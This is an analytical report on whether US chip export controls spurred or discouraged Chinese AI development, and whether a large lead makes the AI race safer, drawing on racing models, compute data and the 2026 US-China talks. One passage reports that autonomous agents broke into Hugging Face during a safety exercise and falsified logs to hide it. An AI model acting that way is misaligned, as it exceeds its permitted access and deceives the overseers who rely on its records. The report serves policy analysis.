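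The biggest difference from the AI race is that most of these studies measure whether restricted Chinese companies did more research than other Chinese companies, not whether they caught up with American ones. Chinese technology companies' capital spending was about 16% of the American total in 2025. If a control raised that spending by 49%, the increase Liu and colleagues found for R&D, it would still be about 24% of the American total.

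The companies in these studies could mostly earn a return without beating the leader, so their persistence is weak evidence that a compute gap does not discourage AI developers competing at the frontier. A manufacturer that takes four years to replace an imported part can profit from the replacement even if the original has since improved, but an AI developer that takes four years to match today's best model will no longer be competing at the frontier. The companies' persistence is better evidence about Chinese developers that compete on price or applications.

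Most of the studies also cover years too early to test the AI chip controls directly. Data in the study of the 2007 controls end in 2013, and data in most of the Entity List studies end by 2022. Jin and colleagues' comparison of software projects covers the period of the later chip rules, but it doesn't measure developers' spending on research.

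## Can the effect of the controls be separated from other causes?

The effect of the controls can be only partly separated from other causes, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. The leading Chinese technology companies made about $65 billion of capital investments in 2025, up from roughly $25 billion in 2024, but that increase could have happened whether the controls reduced investment or raised it. The controls cut investment by 19% if the companies would have spent $80 billion with free access to Nvidia's chips, and raised it by 30% if they would have spent $50 billion.

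The answer also depends on when one thinks the controls began. Most people in the debate date them from October 2022, but Washington restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to SMIC. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how the ZTE case alarmed Chinese leaders and executives. In 2019 YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on replacing American equipment, although no significant American control applied to YMTC yet. Analysts who date the controls from 2022 will see that work as proof that China was pursuing self-sufficiency regardless, while those who date them from 2018 will see it as an effect of American policy.

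### Rival causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days after the first chip rule, and the boom that followed can explain most of the growth in Chinese AI budgets. American companies, which needed no licence to buy Nvidia's chips at home, raised their budgets too. The boom explains much less of the spending on Chinese lithography and other chipmaking tools, which Beijing had wanted for years.

China's 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. An official roadmap of September 2015 called for Chinese companies to supply 30% of the equipment for 20-to-14-nanometre production before 2025, and to make EUV machines before 2030. The government also often provided significant funding for the compute used to develop China's first large language models, according to a survey by GovAI, a research centre. The goal of self-reliance therefore predates the controls, as FDD's *Why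 Export Controls Work* (2025) stresses, but that doesn't show how much Beijing would have spent on it if foreign supply had stayed reliable.

Other events would have lowered Chinese effort with or without chip controls. In late 2020 Chinese regulators began a campaign against the country's internet companies, starting with the cancelled stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Venture capital for Chinese start-ups fell after 2021, and in August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. Caution and lack of money could therefore explain some of the low spending in 2022 and 2023, and why some start-ups later stopped training large models. Conversely, the end of the campaign could make it seem that the controls spurred spending. By February 2025 Xi was meeting technology executives, as The Cipher Brief recounts, and companies that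 had regained confidence would have spent more even if chips had been no scarcer.

Stockpiling is a response to the controls, but it distorts the timing of spending. Suppose a factory needs ten machines a year, buys twenty because it expects a ban, and buys none the next year. Its spending doubles and then falls to zero, which looks like escalation followed by discouragement even though its plans haven't changed. Something like this happened with foreign chipmaking tools. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less for a while because they were still absorbing machines they had bought early.

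The last rival cause is that followers know a method works before they spend money on it, which affects their results more than their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Several developers, including DeepSeek, likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold compute gap, partly because a new training run takes months. If copying were easy, followers should also need fewer experiments. Two Chinese developers have disclosed enough to check this, and Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits the prediction but Zhipu does not.

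### Did effort change when the rules did?

If the controls drove Chinese behaviour, the data should show a change soon after each rule. Epoch AI compared the training compute of 49 leading Chinese language models with that of 60 models from elsewhere. Between late 2021 and January 2025, compute per model grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. The best-fitting break in the Chinese trend falls in October 2021, a year before the first chip rule, and another version of the analysis puts it in April 2021. The slower growth therefore seems to have begun during the regulatory campaign, while most Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

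The controls may still have made the slowdown worse. Epoch AI allowed the fitted line to bend only once, so a second, smaller slowdown after the stricter rule of October 2023 would not show up.

Research spending measures effort more directly than training compute does. CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. It suggests that these companies were already absorbing nearly as much money as they could use, and that stockpiling foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. CSIS says the data can't settle the matter. Still, the data count against the simple claim that the controls started the boom.

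Timing also weakens some of the evidence that the controls hurt China. In a 2026 article for CSIS, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell report that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls began. But Washington issued the October rule with only 12 weeks of the year left. Output in those weeks would have had to drop by about 42% to account for the whole fall, and the rule largely spared the older kinds of chip that China mostly makes.

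The evidence fits the December 2024 rule on memory and equipment better. The Cipher Brief reports that overall Chinese investment in chips dipped slightly in early 2025, while spending on chipmaking equipment, which the rule targeted, jumped by more than 53%. But Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, notes in a commentary for RAND that industry had leaked the restrictions in July 2024, five months before they appeared. Companies therefore had time to plan, and some of the extra spending may have gone to machines they feared would be restricted next.

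### Did the most exposed companies react most?

If the controls discouraged Chinese developers, those that depended heavily on foreign chips should have retreated first. The start-ups that retreated don't fit this pattern well. 01.AI gave up very large models around the beginning of 2025, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20 legally and rent better chips abroad. Moonshot, which relied heavily on overseas data centres, kept training. Application firms, which were less exposed, were still planning new data centres. Alibaba's reaction best matches its exposure. The company also rented heavily abroad, and its chief executive raised the possibility of lower compute targets the same month Washington restricted overseas rental.

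Start-ups tend to be short of both money and chips, so their behaviour alone can't show which shortage mattered. Comparing a company that has plenty of money but few chips with one that has plenty of chips but little money would help. DeepSeek was close to the first case in 2024, when its founder said money had never been the problem, and it kept developing models. No Chinese developer is an obvious example of the second.

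Exposed and protected companies also draw on some of the same compute. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that start-ups can rent compute in China from Alibaba and ByteDance, and that some are building their own data centres. A platform's chip stockpile may therefore reduce the controls' effect on its smaller rivals, while start-ups that lose access to chips in Malaysia will compete with other companies for chips in China. Comparing exposed companies with protected ones would then understate the effect on both.

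### What happened where there were no controls?

China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American export controls on that equipment. It also built a leading electric car industry with help from foreign companies such as Tesla. In older kinds of chip, which the American rules mostly don't cover, Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to Shivakumar and colleagues. Large, state-backed pushes into an industry are normal for China, so we can't assume that the controls caused the one in AI chips. CSIS finds that the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of the controls on it.

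Even within AI, not everyone was short of chips. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, many of them in badly run data centres. He suggests that the controls may have convinced state-owned companies that buying AI chips was a political duty, though he calls the evidence for this weak. If he is right, the controls caused some of the increase in Chinese spending, but that spending did little to help China compete.

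Europe is a rough test of whether a country can fall behind without facing export controls. European companies could generally buy Nvidia's best chips, yet Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch's newsletter describes the French developer Mistral as relatively short of compute. China would quite possibly have had a large compute gap even without the controls.

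But Europe is a poor guide to what China would have done without controls. It has no internet company as large as ByteDance or Tencent to pay for chips, and its businesses can usually buy access to American models, so they have less need to build their own. Recently they have had reason to worry about losing that access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and restored the more widely used one on 1 July. If European spending on AI now rises sharply, that would be some evidence that losing access, or the fear of losing it, makes a laggard try harder.

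### The published verdicts

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, is probably the best-known defence of the controls. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that developers spend whatever they save through efficiency on building better models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce their need for chips. He thought DeepSeek's costs were in line with the industry's usual downward trend, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that the controls would matter most then, so a good Chinese model in 2025 did not show that they had failed.

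Enforcement is the controls' weak point. Amodei wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He valued 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be worth about $13 billion. Newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, so the sum would be somewhat lower for them, but still far more than he thought easy to hide. Rented chips helped bring the national total into the millions by 2026, though no single company had nearly that many. Readers on the forum LessWrong also raised the possibility, in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that China might steal such a model, although it would still need enough chips to run it.

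Heim agrees that the effect will grow, but he looks for it in how much AI work a country can support rather than in the quality of its best model. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them widely. A country short of compute can likewise train a competitive model, but it can support fewer developers, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Moonshot's decision to turn away subscribers in 2026 is the kind of effect he describes. His argument is hard to test, though. Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have," and a supporter can cite a Chinese lag as evidence that the controls work or, if there is no lag, say that the damage is elsewhere.

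Nvidia's Jensen Huang took the opposite view in May 2025, calling the controls "a failure" (Axios, 2025) and saying that they gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up (Quartz). Tech Policy Press' *The China chip strategy that is backfiring on America* makes a similar argument about Huawei. The most persuasive part of this case is American Affairs' argument that without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools.

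But this is mostly evidence about willingness and market share. CSIS's study of toolmakers points out that wanting to replace foreign technology is not enough to produce a replacement. For AI models, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) relied on DeepSeek's efficiency, much of which has other explanations. Critics also tend to confuse the claim that the controls fail with the claim that they backfire, which would mean they leave China trying harder or advancing faster than it otherwise would. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, which could be true even if they had no effect on Chinese effort.

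Miller concluded in July 2025 that the controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed Chinese models. He is unusual in spelling out what he thinks would have happened without the controls. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, the state would have increased its support, and SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western companies might then have invested less, for fear of Chinese competition. Each step is plausible, but SMIC would also have had to learn to use the machines well. Samsung and Intel both have them, yet in Miller's scenario they would still have ended up behind SMIC.

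### Facts and time horizons

| | Effect on Chinese chipmaking | State of Chinese models | What comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Chinese chips not competitive any time soon | DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind | Controls decisive in 2026–2027, if well enforced |
| Heim, for RAND | Substantially slowed | Likely to match American ones in 2025 | Controls may matter more as training clusters grow |
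| Miller, for AI Frontiers | Severely slowed | Fairly evenly matched with American ones | Depends on chip output, smuggling and the direction of AI research |
| Huang, in Quartz | Speeded up | Speeded up | Stronger Chinese rivals |
| Shivakumar and colleagues, for CSIS | Limited at the most advanced level, speeded up elsewhere | Large models slower to reach users | American advantage may be temporary |

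Some of these differences are factual, and later evidence bears on them. Heim and Miller overrated Chinese models. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Miller also relied on the US commerce secretary's statement that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis counted about 805,000 shipped, although many contained dies made by TSMC.

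Other disagreements are only apparent. Without the controls, Miller thinks SMIC would have been stronger, and according to American Affairs, Chinese toolmakers would have been weaker. Both can be right, since SMIC would have grown by buying foreign machines. Whether the controls helped or hurt "the Chinese chip industry" then depends on how much weight one gives to chips made now versus tools that may be good enough later.

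In an article discussed in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that decisions about chip controls depend largely on whether AI is heading quickly towards superintelligence or will level off for a long time. Someone who expects the decisive years to come soon can support the controls even if they will eventually strengthen China's chip industry. Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), which opposes the controls, observes that the debate has already moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it.

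Analysts still disagree about when the controls will hurt China most. Shivakumar and colleagues expect them to hurt now and matter less as China's own industry improves. Harithas, also writing for CSIS, expects the reverse, because China can assemble enough chips for today's training runs but will fall short when a single model needs millions. Who is right depends on whether Chinese chip supply grows faster than the compute needed at the frontier. So far it has not. Training compute for leading models outside China grew almost fivefold a year up to January 2025, while the computing power of Huawei's chip output will rise by only about 55% in 2026. China's position would improve if frontier training runs grew more slowly, or if Chinese factories solved their memory problem first.

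## Does the episode support a large lead as a way to make the race safer?

The episode gives only weak support to the idea that a large lead makes the race safer. American developers slowed down for a time in 2026, but only after accidents with their own AI systems, and they had been ahead of China for years by then. Their lead gave them room to pause, but it doesn't seem to have caused the pause.

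A large lead is supposed to make the race safer in two ways. A leader that is far ahead has time for testing and safeguards, because nobody will overtake it in the meantime. And a discouraged laggard stops pressing the leader to hurry. The leading Chinese developers kept spending and kept training large models, so the second effect has had little opportunity to occur.

### A model of racing and safety

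*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e, called enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

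Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can take precautions up to that level without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

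| Leader's lead (Δ) | Leader's safety level if enmity is 0.5 | Leader's safety level if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A larger lead makes the race safer, but so does lower enmity, and a policy can affect both. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

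The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, it is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks.

Capability is fixed in this model, so unlike the contest models it can't show whether a laggard gives up. The race also ends when the first AI is built. Commey studies a later decision, in which a developer already has a dangerous model and can publish or withhold it. Withholding delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. A year after the developer decides to withhold, the attackers have a 61% chance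 of having found a substitute, and the defenders have a 50% chance. These rates are assumptions and Commey's model isn't about racing, but it qualifies the case for a large lead, because a careful winner gives limited protection if less careful developers arrive a year later.

### Is six months a large lead?

The American lead is somewhere between 5:1 and 16:1 in compute, but only about six months in the models themselves. Whether six months is enough depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

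Developers with a six-month lead can't slow down enough to gain a year of extra time without falling behind. Suppose American developers are six and a half months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead is gone after 13 months, and the Americans have gained six and a half months of extra time. A gentler slowdown would make the lead last longer but gain the same amount of extra time.

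This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. Chinese developers train on American models' outputs and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. On those figures, a slowdown could gain up to about 14 months, which is just inside Amodei's range.

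The effect on the lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, to reduce the lead substantially but not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer would reduce it less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for them. But delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, and one of Amodei's main worries is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors.

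The compute gap leaves some room for safety work. The Institute for Progress calculated that a sixteenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of about 13 months. If that is right, and each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by the same number of months, American developers could move half of their training compute to safety work and lose a little over three months of their lead.

However, the United States has more than one competitor in the race. In the model, the leader's precautions depend on its distance from the second team, and the second team at the frontier is probably American. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes frontier progress as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip controls against China don't change the distance between those two. A Chinese rival could still matter more if it minded losing much more than an American rival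 did, but there is no good way to measure that. Amodei's plan addresses the American rivalry by asking frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He concedes that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

### What American developers did with their lead

For most of the period, American developers used their advantage to go faster. OpenAI, for example, expanded its compute several times over in 2024 and 2025. A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 changed the situation. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

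OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that by 25 September OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after further incidents with its agents.

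The August pauses used up only a small part of a six-month lead. The lead had been about the same size since early 2025, so it can't explain why the companies paused when they did, but it probably affected how much they were willing to slow down. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down on their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development.

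In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kumari quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei treats the lead as room to slow down for safety, while Trump treats it as something to protect. A larger lead won't make a government that shares Trump's view more cautious, because that government will want to keep the larger lead too.

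American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House at the end of September. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those commitments could make development safer, but they don't require anyone to slow down.

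*Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects the opposite approach, in which a country gives up safety rules to gain a lead. It argues mainly that such leads disappear within months, citing the gap in benchmark performance between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The American lead has lasted longer than one would have expected from those figures, but it is still too short to justify permanently giving up a safety rule.

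### Did Chinese developers trade safety for speed?

The public evidence is too thin to say. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using was for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he is an official of the rival government, and in the Hugging Face case the agents ran on American models. The joint American and British assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more careful, but it measured how well the model could hack, which is little evidence of how thoroughly Moonshot had tested it.

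The evidence from Chinese developers' known actions is mixed. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent all took steps to make their new models less useful for cyberattacks. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only 12 days after it began selling access, which gave outsiders little time to find faults before the release became irreversible.

Showing that the race made Chinese developers less careful would require data on how long they tested their models, and how much compute they used for testing, before and after the controls. A chip shortage could plausibly increase or reduce safety testing. Safety tests need chips, so a developer with few chips may skip some tests, but slower training also leaves more time for testing.

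### The later costs of escalation

Escalation creates two risks that outlast any lead. The first is a Chinese chip supply outside American control. As long as Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, Washington can offer chips in return for limits on their use, or threaten to cut off the supply. It could also use Nvidia's new tracking technology to help verify an agreement, but it can't do any of this with Huawei's chips.

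The loss of leverage is modest so far, because Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. But Beijing has already kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, so offering chips is worth less in a negotiation. Washington may also not want to offer them. In November Trump suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" and had helped other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

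A separate supply would also make China's progress harder to see. CSIS argues that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the Americans, and that it could hide a large cluster's electricity use at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam. It suggests that the United States might not discover a major Chinese advance for one or two years. With a six-month lead and information that old, a leader could not tell how much time it had left for safety work. This is a forecast, though, and the best-known Chinese laboratories have so far published their methods and often their weights.

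Those published weights are the other lasting risk, because neither government can recall them. If Chinese open-weight models continue to match American ones after six months or so, an American company that withholds a dangerous capability can keep it out of circulation for only about that long. The chip shortage is at most one of several reasons for Chinese openness, so the controls are at most partly responsible. Open weights also help people who defend computer systems. In Commey's model, a release that is equally useful to attackers and defenders adds more to the capability of whichever group would have waited longer for a substitute, which at the baseline rates is the defenders. Small-time attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, may gain even more.

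### Has the lead bought time for an agreement?

Supporters of the controls can reply that even a short delay is valuable if governments use it to agree on rules. The US–China dialogue on AI is the first real test of this. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had held a first round of talks by 24 September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements from a day or two later. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing called them an AI dialogue, but both described exchanges of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

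| Subject | What the governments have said | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Each side will be able to warn the other quickly about serious AI incidents | A public threshold for what counts as serious |
| Dialogue | The next exchange would take place in November; Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release | A public report of a formal November session, as of early December |
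| Military AI | Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must take part in major military decisions | A written text, or a way to check compliance |

Bessent's remarks on testing come from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

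Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, the consultant, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. None of these measures limits how fast either country trains or releases models.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said one difficulty is that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This suggests a larger lead would help, because a laggard with no hope of winning has less to lose by accepting limits.

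But a laggard may refuse limits that would keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had combined his call for a slower pace with support for tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this combination may increase both the lead and the enmity.

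It is also doubtful that the lead brought about the talks. They began about two months after the Hugging Face attack, when the lead had been about the same size for more than a year. A shared fear of accidents explains the timing at least as well.

The controls have not prevented talks on narrow risks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were openly friendly when they met, three days after Washington restricted overseas chip rental, although disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. An agreement to limit training would be much harder to reach. Each government would probably want to check how much compute the other was using, and a growing share of China's compute will come from chips that no American company made or can track.
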